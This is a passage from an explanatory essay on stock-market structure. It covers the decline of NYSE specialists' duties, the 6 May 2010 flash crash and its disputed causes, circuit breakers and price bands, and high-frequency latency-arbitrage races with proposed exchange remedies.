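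Automation also made ordinary trading cheaper. Until 2003, specialists published the NYSE's best prices by hand. The exchange then introduced software that updated these prices whenever orders changed, which helped trading programs react faster. It switched some shares before others, so researchers could compare the two groups. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads in the shares of large companies.

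This is good evidence for automation but weaker evidence for dropping the specialists' duties, because the specialists still had those duties in 2003 and were working in the same market as the programs while spreads narrowed.

The fund manager Vanguard told the SEC in 2010 that regulatory changes and high-frequency trading had cut long-term investors' costs by about half a percentage point over the decade. According to Vanguard, a fund that earned 9% a year and replaced all its shares within the year would have earned 8% without those savings. Vanguard invests for its clients and does not make its money from the spread, so its view carries more weight than a trading firm's would.

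### Second thoughts in 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and many automated traders withdrew from the market. These traders had no duty to stay. Four months later, Schapiro said in her speech that the specialists' traditional obligations had "fallen by the wayside". She said that most registered market makers had minimal duties, and that many of the firms supplying the most quotes were not registered as market makers.

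She asked whether firms that act as market makers in normal times should have to support the market "in reasonable ways in tough times". She also asked whether they should be free to switch to aggressive selling when prices fall, which the negative obligation had prohibited. The NYSE had defended dropping that obligation by arguing that specialists no longer knew more than other traders. But the obligation also stopped a powerful trader from making a fall worse, which a trader can do without private information.

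Schapiro did not want to bring back the old trading floor, and she told reporters the SEC was only in the "early stages of thinking" about new obligations. An obligation on every large market maker would have been the kind of common rule that solves the two-broker game. It would have removed the advantage of traders who quote on calm days and leave on bad ones. It might also have widened spreads, since firms would have had to cover the cost of staying.

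### Two trading halts in July 2015

In the week of 6 July 2015, unrelated technical faults stopped trading on two US exchanges at different times, while all the others stayed open. One halt removed designated market makers and the other removed only voluntary ones, which gave researchers a rare chance to compare the same market with and without designated market makers. Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi (2017), in *Designated market makers still matter*, found that liquidity, meaning how easily and cheaply investors can trade, fell across the whole market when the designated market makers were removed but did not change when only voluntary ones were.

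SEC staff published figures on the NYSE's halt of 8 July in *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016). The halt lasted from 11:32 a.m. to 3:10 p.m. Between 11:24 and 11:43, the average spread on NYSE-listed shares rose by 47%, from $18.30 to $26.90 for every $10,000 of shares. On Nasdaq-listed shares it rose by less than 2%. The value of the shares on offer at the best prices fell by 20% for NYSE listings and by 3% for Nasdaq listings.

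Spreads rose most for small companies' shares, by 51%, compared with 33% for large companies' shares. But most of the lost depth was in large companies' shares. The total value of trading stayed within its normal range because investors went to other exchanges.

The SEC's figures do not show how much of this was due to designated market makers, because the halt also removed every other order on the NYSE. The comparison with the other halt is meant to address this problem, but it is imperfect because the NYSE quoted the best price for its own listings more of the time than any other exchange. Its closure would probably have hurt more even without designated market makers.

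*Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality* (2018) avoids this difficulty by comparing stocks just above and just below an NYSE threshold of a million shares traded a day. The two groups trade much alike, but designated market makers have a stricter quoting duty and larger rewards in the stocks below the threshold. In those stocks, the cost of trading was about 10% lower and depth was greater. Most of the improvement came from traders on other exchanges, who apparently quoted better prices when the NYSE's designated market makers had to.

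A reform in Chile had a similar effect. The government gave tax benefits to companies that hired a designated market maker for their shares, and spreads narrowed considerably. Van Kervel (2025) attributed about half of the improvement to the market makers' obligations and the rest to voluntary traders who followed them. In both countries, requiring a few traders to keep trading seems to have encouraged others to compete. The two-broker game leaves out this possibility, because a careful broker in it only loses business to its rival.

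### The closed floor in 2020

On 23 March 2020 the NYSE closed its trading floor because of Covid-19 and became fully electronic for two months. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared NYSE and Nasdaq shares before and after the closure. Nasdaq had no floor to close, and the comparison removes the pandemic effects common to both groups. Spreads on the NYSE shares widened relative to those on the Nasdaq shares, and pricing errors (temporary gaps between a share's price and its estimated value) grew. *Not so fast, robots* (2023), a University at Buffalo press release on the study, put the increase in pricing errors at 2–6%.

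The NYSE later reopened the floor in two partial steps with different conditions. Brogaard and colleagues concluded from these steps that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that programs lack. Roesch also suggested that clients benefit when they can give a broker some freedom over how to carry out an order.

The closure is better evidence about human contact than about the duty to trade, because the duty remained in place while people left the building. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020), designated market makers kept working remotely, while floor brokers could not trade at all.

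The Congressional Research Service found that early studies of the closure disagreed. The NYSE's researchers reported wider spreads and much less liquidity in the last half hour of the day. They compared a month when the market crashed with several weeks when it recovered, and the exchange had an interest in defending its floor.

Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found that the closing auction, which sets each share's final price of the day, improved while the trading floor was closed. Before the closure, only floor brokers could freely enter or change orders in the last ten minutes, and other investors did not see those orders until 3:55 p.m. The exchange had matched 56% of the final volume by then, compared with 84% during the closure. The price published at 3:55 was also about 31% closer to the final price during the closure. These gains, measured relative to Nasdaq, disappeared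 when the floor reopened on 26 May.

The findings on spreads and on the closing auction are compatible, because floor brokers may help the market during the day while their privileges at the close make it harder for everyone else to judge supply and demand. Hu and Murphy suggest that those privileges may partly subsidise firms that run floor operations and also have a designated market maker's duties. If so, the floor still partly keeps the specialist's old bargain of privileges in return for duties, and ordinary investors pay for some of it through a less transparent close.

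### Duties in a falling market

Most of this evidence concerns normal trading or a technical fault. A duty to trade matters most when prices are falling, and the evidence from those periods is less reassuring. The NYSE reports that its own designated market makers participated 7.3% more on volatile days, while market makers without their obligations participated 11% less. However, volatile days test the duty much less severely than a crash would.

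In *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied steep price falls in 37 large French shares traded in Paris in 2013. The designated market makers were all high-frequency traders. They bought from the sellers when a single share fell, but when several fell together they became sellers themselves, and slower traders did the buying.

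Their contract allowed this. They had to quote prices to buy and sell for 95% of the day, so they could be absent for about 25 minutes of an eight-and-a-half-hour session. The rest of the time, they could meet that rule with quotes well away from the best price, because the separate requirement to be at the best price was low and the exchange averaged it over a month. The contract offered no extra reward for staying in a crisis. A firm that broke the contract risked losing its discount on fees, which could be worth much less than what it would lose by buying in a falling market.

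The Paris exchange had introduced these contracts to protect its market share from electronic rivals, so competition between exchanges can create a duty to trade as well as weaken one. This duty made the exchange more attractive on ordinary days, when investors compare spreads, but gave much less protection when many shares fell at once.

### Who removed the duty

The NYSE and the SEC chose openly to remove parts of the specialist's duty. The exchange proposed dropping the negative obligation and gave its reasons, and the SEC examined them before approving the change. But nobody seems to have chosen the conditions that made the old duty so hard to keep, and those conditions could arise without anyone intending to end the specialist's role. Investors sent their orders wherever trading was cheapest or fastest, the SEC promoted lower prices and more competition, and new venues opened to win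 business.

Competition was a major cause of the change. Customers moved to venues without specialists, and the NYSE named those venues as a reason for changing its rules. Keeping the old rules would probably not have saved the old duty, because specialist firms were already disappearing. LaBranche, the largest in 2008, left the business in January 2010 even though its duties had become lighter. It said it would seek higher profits elsewhere.

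A month later Getco, a high-frequency trading firm, bought the right to act as designated market maker in 350 NYSE shares. Getco had cheaper technology and evidently thought the role was worth taking on with its lighter duties. The NYSE also pays designated market makers directly for performing these duties. Its fact sheet, *Designated Market Makers*, lists rebates for quoting at the best price and for the number of shares quoted there, plus a flat fee to encourage better quotes in less active shares.

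The case therefore partly supports the claim that competition removes safety margins. Competition made the specialists' full duty too expensive for them, and it was then deliberately replaced with a lighter one that still improves trading on most days. It is harder to judge whether investors lost much protection in a crash, because the old duty applied only "so far as practicable" and specialists always had limited capital. The clearest loss was the ban on selling into a falling market for one's own profit. Restoring that ban on the NYSE alone would not have covered traders on other venues, which by 2010 handled about three-quarters of the volume in NYSE-listed shares.

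## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and trading halts

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, with no news to explain either movement. This flash crash is the best-documented case of automated traders withdrawing from a falling market. It also led US exchanges to adopt common rules for halting trading.

### Thirty-six minutes

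The crash began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. They trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and in May 2010 each was worth about $55,000. The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC published a joint report on the crash that September. The agencies had used an early version of the analysis in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), which quotes the report's timeline at length.

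Market depth was already shrinking. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, the SEC official Berman (2010) said that waiting buy orders fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Each minute, its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If traders then panicked and volume rose to 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes.

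High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, but they did not keep what they bought for long. As a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Once they reached these levels, they largely traded with each other. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, according to the joint report, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. These trades still counted as volume, so they allowed the selling program to sell faster.

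Other traders bought futures and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:40 buyers' orders had shrunk to 15,000 contracts, and by 2:45:28 to fewer than 1,050. The futures price had fallen by 5.1% since 2:32. The spread did not show the danger, because it stayed narrow as long as there were orders close to the current price, and the depth had been lost further away.

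At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped trading for five seconds. The exchange stops matching orders when a cascade of stop orders would move the E-mini price more than six index points, or about half a per cent. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. During the pause traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, and an auction then sets a new starting price. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

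Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. The consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 at 2:50. The one-cent prices came from stub quotes, which are offers to trade at prices so far from the market that the trader doesn't expect anyone to accept them. A market maker could meet a requirement to quote at all times by bidding a cent and asking $100,000. When the real bids disappeared, automatic orders to sell at any price traded against the stub quotes.

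Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*, reported that 326 securities fell by more than 60%. The exchanges cancelled about 20,000 trades, nearly 70% of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

After the crash, the exchanges decided to cancel only trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. This penalised some of the traders who had helped to stop the fall. For example, a trader might have bought 1,000 shares at $15 after a fall from $40, then sold them at $20 as the price recovered. The exchange would have cancelled the purchase, which was 62.5% below the earlier price, but not the sale, which was only 50% below. The trader would then have owed 1,000 shares that cost $40 each to replace, turning a $5,000 profit into a $20,000 loss. Traders who expect their purchases to be cancelled in this way have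 a good reason to stay out of the next crash.

### Why traders left

SEC staff spent the summer of 2010 interviewing market makers, high-frequency traders, brokers and fund managers. Firms said that prices were moving too fast and that they had reached their limits on losses, positions or system capacity. They could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Trading on wrong data would have been unsafe, and many firms did not want to trade even if the data were right. Berman said the staff had expected to hear mostly about technical faults and differences between exchanges.

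Berman gave the example of Procter & Gamble, one of the largest US companies. Its shares were down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next, when almost 500,000 of them traded. Berman thought roughly $25 million would have been enough to buy at the 23% discount, but nobody had put up the money, although the price rose by more than 25% over the following five minutes.

The loss limits and automatic pauses worked as safety margins for the firms that used them. But when many firms stopped trading at different moments, they removed the market depth that everyone else relied on, including firms that were still trading. One firm's caution therefore harmed others. The two-broker game leaves out this effect because only carelessness harms the rival in that game.

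### The dispute over the cause

The joint report traced the crash to the large sale on an afternoon when traders were nervous. James Angel, a finance professor, similarly called it "a case of sloppy order execution" in the Los Angeles Times (2010). But half of the 75,000 contracts were sold after 2:45, while the price was recovering, so the sale alone cannot explain the timing. Berman answered that the sale took a few minutes to change how other traders behaved.

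The role of high-frequency traders is more contested. In a 2014 draft of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed" to it. The more restrained version published in 2017 reports that the relationship between price changes and high-frequency traders' holdings did not change significantly while prices fell, although it did change for the slower market makers.

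High-frequency traders were already trading aggressively before the crash. Over the previous three days, they made about 34% of the sales that accepted a waiting buyer's price, and 55% of those sales among the last 100 contracts sold before the price dropped a step. They took the last bids at the higher price just before those bids disappeared, and they behaved similarly on 6 May. On a calm day, this makes a small price change happen milliseconds sooner. The 2014 draft argued that in a falling market it makes the fall steeper. Shortly before the five-second pause, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further as they sold.

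This is convincing evidence that high-frequency traders did not start the crash. Longer-term investors, as a group, sold over 30,000 more contracts than they bought, several times the most that high-frequency traders held at any point. It is less convincing evidence that high-frequency traders were useful. Berman found that 17 of these firms made 40% to 50% of the share trades by value that day, and that they took about as much liquidity from the market as they supplied.

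In April 2015 the US authorities named a new suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misjudge supply or demand. His program placed four to six very large sell orders at least three price steps above the best offer, close enough for others to see but too far away to trade. The program moved the orders whenever the price moved.

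Sarao admitted the conduct the following year. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he ran the program for more than four hours on 6 May and changed its orders over 81,000 times. The orders were worth $170 million to just over $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the market. He agreed to pay more than $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that Sarao had spent four months in jail after his arrest, and that in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, citing his help in catching other cheats.

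Sarao was guilty of spoofing, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) judged it "highly unlikely" that he had caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, they examined every change in the E-mini orders to the millisecond and found that large orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They thought the big sale and the unsettled market were enough to explain the crash.

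Two further facts support Aldrich and colleagues' conclusion. Sarao used the program on over 400 trading days, according to the CFTC, and only one of them had a flash crash. He also cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. Removing them should, if anything, have helped the price. The CFTC could reply that his orders had already frightened buyers away, and it claimed only that he contributed to the conditions for a crash. Aldrich and colleagues could not rule out such a contribution, because nobody outside the trading firms knows what those firms' programs were reacting to.

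Another explanation is that the links between markets failed. Normally, some traders buy where a large seller has pushed the price down and immediately sell in another market, so the seller in effect reaches buyers everywhere. Menkveld (2017) argued that these traders withdrew on 6 May, leaving the seller with only local buyers. *INSEAD Knowledge*, a business school's magazine, reported that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were the first to crash. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, the study behind this claim, calls its evidence suggestive. Prices might also have diverged because the crash had already begun. If the explanation is right, the competition that split share trading between many exchanges made the market more vulnerable to crashes.

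### Which margin was missing

The selling program had no limit on price or time. This omission was a mistake that competition does not explain. A limit would have cost the fund company little, no rival gained from its absence, and the company sold many of its contracts at poor prices.

Whether competition reduced the market's depth is harder to judge. Unlike the NYSE, the E-mini market had never imposed duties on market makers, so competition could not have removed them. But Kirilenko and colleagues suggest in their 2014 draft how competition could have reduced depth anyway. If faster traders regularly take the best prices first, slower market makers are left with the worse trades. Staying in the market all day then costs them more, so they hold smaller positions and can absorb less when a large seller arrives. Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure this cost because the CFTC had closed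 academic access to the data.

A panic can also leave a market short of buyers without automated competition. At an SEC round table in June 2010 (*Panel 1 Transcript*, 2010), Ian Domowitz of the brokerage ITG described 28 May 1962, when IBM's shares fell by almost 5.5% in less than 19 minutes. Specialists still had their full duty then, and no trading programs competed with them, but they failed to stop the fall.

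The effect of competition is clearest in the trading halts. The CME could stop E-mini trading because the contract traded nowhere else. The NYSE's safeguard briefly halted automatic trading in a share when its price moved too far, but firms could send their orders to rival exchanges that traded the same shares. Firms told the SEC that the NYSE's halts had not prevented them from trading. Competition made the NYSE's safeguard far less effective, although the NYSE kept it.

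The flash crash is mixed evidence on whether competition removes safety margins. A mistake started it, and the thin market depth has several possible causes. But competition between exchanges did make a trading pause useless unless all of them adopted it.

### Common pauses and price bands

Less than two weeks after the crash, the SEC published a plan for a common circuit breaker. The exchanges began a trial about six weeks after the crash. If a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, every exchange paused trading in it for five minutes. In September the exchanges extended the trial to the 1,000 or so largest companies and some funds. The SEC also approved fixed rules for cancelling mistaken trades and banned stub quotes.

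The new breaker stopped trading in about a dozen shares in its first few months. Berman called the trial successful but said the industry now preferred price bands. These block trades outside a set range and pause trading in a share only if its price stays at the edge of that range. A pause triggered by a completed trade starts only after a bad trade has gone through, and one mistyped order can set it off, whereas a band rejects the bad trade and lets other trades continue.

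The exchanges introduced price bands in 2013. They also revised the market-wide circuit breaker, which was created after the 1987 crash. It had not stopped trading on 6 May 2010 because its lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, and the Dow had fallen by about 9%.

| US limit from 2013 | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Band for large companies and many funds | 5% from the average price of the last five minutes | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
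| Band for most other shares | 10% from the same average | The same |
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 2 | 13% fall | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 3 | 20% fall | Trading ends for the day |

If a large company's shares have averaged $40, they can trade only within a band from $38 to $42. This rule would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture shares on 6 May 2010. The bands are wider for very low-priced shares. Level 1 and 2 trading halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the day.

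The case for trading pauses relies heavily on the five-second pause in 2010. Charles Jones, a finance professor at Columbia, told the SEC's round table that the pause had ended the crash, and he cited research in which auctions set better prices than continuous trading in times of stress. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended more short pauses because nobody gains by being first during a pause, so traders have time to decide what they are willing to pay.

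Aldrich and colleagues were less sure that the pause explained the recovery. They noticed that a public feed of share trades had been running late, and that the delay began to grow at about the time the crash started. Once trades were 90 seconds late, the feed began to label them as delayed, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could now tell which prices were old. The researchers called this explanation preliminary and accepted that the pause might also have been necessary. Nobody can separate the two explanations with only one crash to study.

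### Three tests of the breakers

On 24 August 2015 US shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. The price bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses that day, most of them in exchange-traded funds, and some funds paused several times.

These pauses made pricing harder. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning many of those shares had not yet opened, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth. When a fund was paused, they also could not use it to offset the risk of holding shares. Many stayed away or quoted poor prices, and when a fund reopened with few buyers, its price could quickly hit the next band. The bands applied to each security separately, even though the prices of a fund and the shares it holds depend on each other. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts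 after a pause.

The market-wide breaker first halted trading under the new thresholds in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The S&P 500 fell by 7% and set off a level 1 halt on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. Three of the halts came within minutes of the opening. Trading resumed after 15 minutes each time, and the index did not reach level 2 on any of those days.

The halts did not end the falls. The index closed 7.6% down on 9 March 2020, 9.5% down on the 12th and 12% down on the 16th. Of the four days with halts, the 18th was the only one on which it finished above the level at which trading had stopped. But investors had real reasons to sell that month, and a pause can only correct a fall caused by confusion or missing buyers. Nothing like the one-cent trades of 2010 happened on a large scale. That is a reasonable result for the circuit breaker, although nobody knows how those days would have gone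 without it.

China had a much worse experience with its market-wide breaker, which took effect at the start of January 2016. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January the index fell 5%, and within minutes of trading resuming, the loss reached 7%. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour in total. The regulator suspended the breaker that night.

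The main flaw was probably that the two thresholds were too close together. When Chinese trading resumed, another fall of two percentage points would close the market. In the United States, the next threshold after a level 1 halt is six percentage points away and triggers only another 15-minute pause.

### The magnet effect

China's circuit breaker may have caused some of the selling it was meant to calm. Traders who fear that a halt will stop them from selling have a reason to sell before it comes, and their sales make a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

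Suppose a share trades at 94 and the market will close for the day if prices fall a little further. An investor who waits expects to get 95 if the market stays open, but only 90 tomorrow if it closes. If *p* is the chance that it closes, waiting is worth 95 − 5*p* on average, so selling now at 94 is better once *p* is above 20%. Each investor who sells for this reason raises *p* for the others, so even a modest fear that the market will close can lead to a closure.

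The example also suggests that the effect should be weaker when investors lose less by being unable to sell. A five-second pause should therefore cause almost no early selling, and a 15-minute pause should cause much less than a closure until the next day.

Jones said in 2010 that researchers had found it very difficult to detect any magnet effect, and that if one existed it was minor. One difficulty is that prices usually get near a limit because something has gone wrong, so a rapid fall towards the limit is weak evidence of a magnet effect. A fair test would compare that fall with the fall on an equally bad day in a market without a limit.

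China provides the strongest evidence for the effect, because the index fell from 5% to 7% down so quickly on both days. On 11 January, after the breaker had been removed, Chinese shares fell by about 5% but did not reach 7%. However, the earlier falls also had other causes. The authorities were letting the currency weaken, and investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire on 8 January. The US halts of March 2020 provide limited evidence, because three of them came so soon after the opening that traders had little time to rush to sell.

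Jones spoke before the Chinese closures, and his conclusion may still hold for short pauses with widely spaced thresholds. But the magnet effect is a serious risk for a breaker that can shut a market for the day after a small further fall.

### Longer trading hours

The US price bands and market-wide circuit breaker were designed for the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. In November 2024 the SEC approved a new exchange, 24X, that planned to trade shares 23 hours a day on weekdays. Fewer traders are active at night, so there are fewer orders available to fill a large trade, and the traders who link one market to another may be absent. The futures sale of 2010 did its damage under these same conditions.

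Like the NYSE before it, an exchange that pauses alone at night may lose business to one that stays open, so night trading needs a common rule as much as daytime trading did. The daytime thresholds may not suit night trading, because a 5% band around the average price over the last five minutes means little for a share that has hardly traded in that time.

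## The race for speed between trading firms

A trading halt gives every firm time to reconsider, but exchanges use halts only after prices have moved sharply. In ordinary trading, the fastest firms have spent two decades shortening the time between receiving information and acting on it. Much of this effort goes into latency arbitrage, where the trade is so obvious that firms compete mainly to make it first.

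### A stale quote in New York

Suppose a market maker in New York offers to sell 1,000 shares of a fund at $400.01. The fund holds the stocks in the S&P 500 index, so its price should follow the price of the index futures that trade in Chicago.

1. The futures price in Chicago jumps by 0.05%. The fund's shares are now worth about $400.20, and the market maker's offer is out of date.
2. The news reaches New York about four thousandths of a second later. Several firms with equally fast connections receive it almost together.
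3. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the offer, while the other firms' programs send orders to buy at $400.01.
4. The exchange's matching engine processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades. If another firm's order comes first, that firm gains $190 and the market maker loses $190.

When public news changes the value of a security, trading firms race to trade against quotes at the old price before the firms that posted them can cancel. Traders call this sniping, and it doesn't require private information. Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that the profit from sniping comes from the design of the exchange. A continuous market processes orders one at a time, so one message has to be first even if every firm learns the news at the same instant and reacts equally fast.

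If five equally fast firms race and one of them is the market maker, the market maker cancels its outdated quote in time in one race out of five. A faster connection improves its odds only until the other four firms buy one too. Suppose two firms share a prize of $10 million a year, and a faster link costs $3 million a year. Without the link, each earns $5 million. If only one buys it, that firm takes the whole prize and keeps $7 million. If both buy it, they split the prize and keep $2 million each. Each firm earns more by buying the link whatever the other does, so both buy it and together spend $6 million to divide the same $10 million. The firms face the same incentives as in the two-broker game, except that they spend on speed instead of skipping checks.

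Budish and colleagues measured how long traders had to profit from price gaps between S&P 500 futures and the largest fund that tracks the index. Faster technology cut the median from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per contract stayed roughly the same.

Market makers recover their losses from sniping through a wider spread. Suppose that in one hour a market maker trades one share each with 36 ordinary investors and four traders who have private information. Five items of public news also set off races for one share each. Every piece of information, private or public, moves the price by 10 cents. If the market maker quotes 2 cents either side of the fair price, it earns 72 cents from the investors and loses 8 cents on each of the nine pieces of information, so it breaks even. Without sniping, it would lose money only to the four informed traders and could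 break even by quoting 1 cent either side.

This calculation includes a loss for the market maker in all five races, although the market maker sometimes cancels its quote in time. A fast firm that quotes also gives up the chance to snipe another firm's quote. With five equal firms, the market maker loses the race four times in five and forgoes a one-in-five chance of winning the prize as a sniper. On average, these two costs add up to the full prize in each race.

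### Measuring the races in London

Ordinary market data record only the orders that change the market. They omit a firm's failed attempt to snipe a quote and a market maker's cancellation that arrives too late. Researchers could therefore see the winners of a race but not the losers, and could not be sure that a race had taken place.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, studied the race for speed using the London Stock Exchange's own messages, including the notices sent to firms whose attempts had failed. The UK's financial regulator, where two of the three worked, used its legal powers to obtain the messages. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages covering the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

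The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The time window for this averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
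| Races a day in an average FTSE 100 share | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common gap between the winner and the first loser | 5–10 microseconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume in races | About 22% |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Race profits as a share of all trading | 0.42 basis points |
| Race profits as a share of trading outside races | 0.53 basis points |

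Chance cannot explain these numbers. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that if messages had arrived at random, an average FTSE 100 share would have had at most about four such coincidences a day. The races were so close that in about 4% of them, small variations in the exchange's own equipment gave the win to a message that had reached the exchange slightly after the losing one.

The six firms that won most of the races also had 87% of the losses. Four of the six mainly sniped other firms' quotes, taking about five times as much volume in races as they offered. Firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the quotes that others took in races, and they rarely tried to cancel those quotes in time.

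A basis point is a hundredth of a per cent, so the cost outside races is about 53p on a £10,000 trade. That is negligible for a household, but it adds up for a large fund, which pays it on every trade. Investors in the sample paid an average effective spread (the gap between buying and selling prices, based on the prices they actually got) of just over 3 basis points. The researchers calculated that ending latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They estimated that the races are worth about £60 million a year in the UK and roughly $5 billion worldwide, although the worldwide figure assumes that other share markets resemble London's.

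The 17% is a model's prediction, and it depends heavily on how close two messages must be to count as a race. The prediction is 7% with a window of 50 microseconds and 42% with one of 3,000 microseconds. Budish had argued for a different market design before he had these data, so the range deserves more attention than the central figure. But even at the low estimate, sniping is a real cost to investors.

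### The time firms gave up

As races got shorter, firms had less time for a person or program to check a decision. The typical winner is ahead by 5 to 10 microseconds, so a firm that spends 10 microseconds on a check will often lose. This helps explain why firms skipped risk checks. The race also discourages firms from confirming a signal before acting on it. In about a fifth of races in London, the winner had lost money one second later. Some of these losses are reasonable, since a bet can make money on average and still fail often, but a firm that waits for better evidence usually misses the quote.

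However, this time existed because communications were slow, not because anyone had designed it as a safety margin. Even the 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 was too short for a person to judge a trade, so programs were already making these decisions alone. Afterwards, programs had less time to check each other. Firms can partly make up for this by setting limits before trading starts, as all nine trading firms in the Chicago Fed's interviews did.

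Fast trading can also overload the market's own systems. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues argued that continuous markets are designed as if computers and communications were infinitely fast, and that this makes them less stable. The delayed price feed on 6 May 2010 is an example of this problem.

The evidence strongly suggests that competition used up time that could have served as a safety margin. Firms bought speed because their rivals did, and the spending made little difference to the total profit they were competing for. The evidence that competition made trading less safe is weaker, because Aquilina and colleagues measured an increase in the cost of trading, not in the number of accidents.

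### Delays at the exchange

IEX, a US exchange since 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a long coil of optical fibre. Like a risk check run by the exchange, an equal delay doesn't change who arrives first. IEX's delay works only because the exchange exempts its own price updates. Investors can leave an order whose price IEX ties to the best quotes on other exchanges. When those quotes change, IEX updates the order while a sniper's order to trade at the old price is still in the coil. A market maker that updates its own quotes doesn't get this protection, although IEX has since added an order type that automatically lowers or raises a displayed quote when a price change looks likely.

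Other exchanges have proposed to delay only the orders that take a quote, so that the firm that posted it can cancel without delay. With a head start of three thousandths of a second, the market maker in New York would almost always cancel in time, so it could quote a narrower spread. Aquilina and colleagues list proposals of this general kind from the Chicago Stock Exchange, Cboe's EDGA exchange, ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange. The CFTC allowed ICE Futures to delay orders in gold and silver futures in 2019, while the SEC rejected EDGA's plan in 2020.

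The main objection is that a protected market maker can also avoid trading with ordinary investors. Suppose a fund sends orders to three exchanges at once, and only the third delays the order. The market maker sees the first two trades and withdraws its quote from the third before the fund's order takes effect. Its quotes would then look more generous than they are. On a calm day the published spread would narrow, but an investor with a large order might get little benefit.

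Neither type of delay gives the sender more time to check, because the exchange still ranks orders by arrival.

### Auctions at fixed intervals

Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions instead, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price. In the New York example, the market maker could cancel at any time before the auction. If it didn't, the snipers would have to outbid each other for its 1,000 shares, which would push the price towards $400.20 and leave them almost no profit.

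Speed would matter only when news arrived just before an auction. A firm 10 microseconds slower than its rival would be at a disadvantage only in the last 10 microseconds of each interval, or one ten-thousandth of the time. Firms would have much less reason to pay for speed, and a program could usually run a 10-microsecond check without losing anything. This remedy comes closer than the others to restoring the time for safety checks.

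Theorists disagree about whether auctions would also make trading cheaper. *Discrete or continuous trading?* (Haas and Zoican, 2016) shows that quotes can go stale in an auction market too, if the auction takes place before a market maker has processed the latest news. In the paper's model, auctions can widen the spread unless they are very frequent or very infrequent. Longer intervals may also make price crashes less severe. Jagannathan found a significant reduction in severity when auctions were held a minute apart, but investors would then have to wait up to a minute to trade.

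When European regulators restricted trading in dark pools, more trading moved to auctions that take less than a second. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* (Zhang and Ibikunle, 2021) linked these auctions to lower losses for market makers from trading against better-informed orders. Liquidity still fell overall, because the auctions offset only part of the harm from the restrictions. The auctions also ran alongside continuous markets, so the evidence doesn't show what would happen if auctions replaced those markets.

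### Taiwan's move to continuous trading

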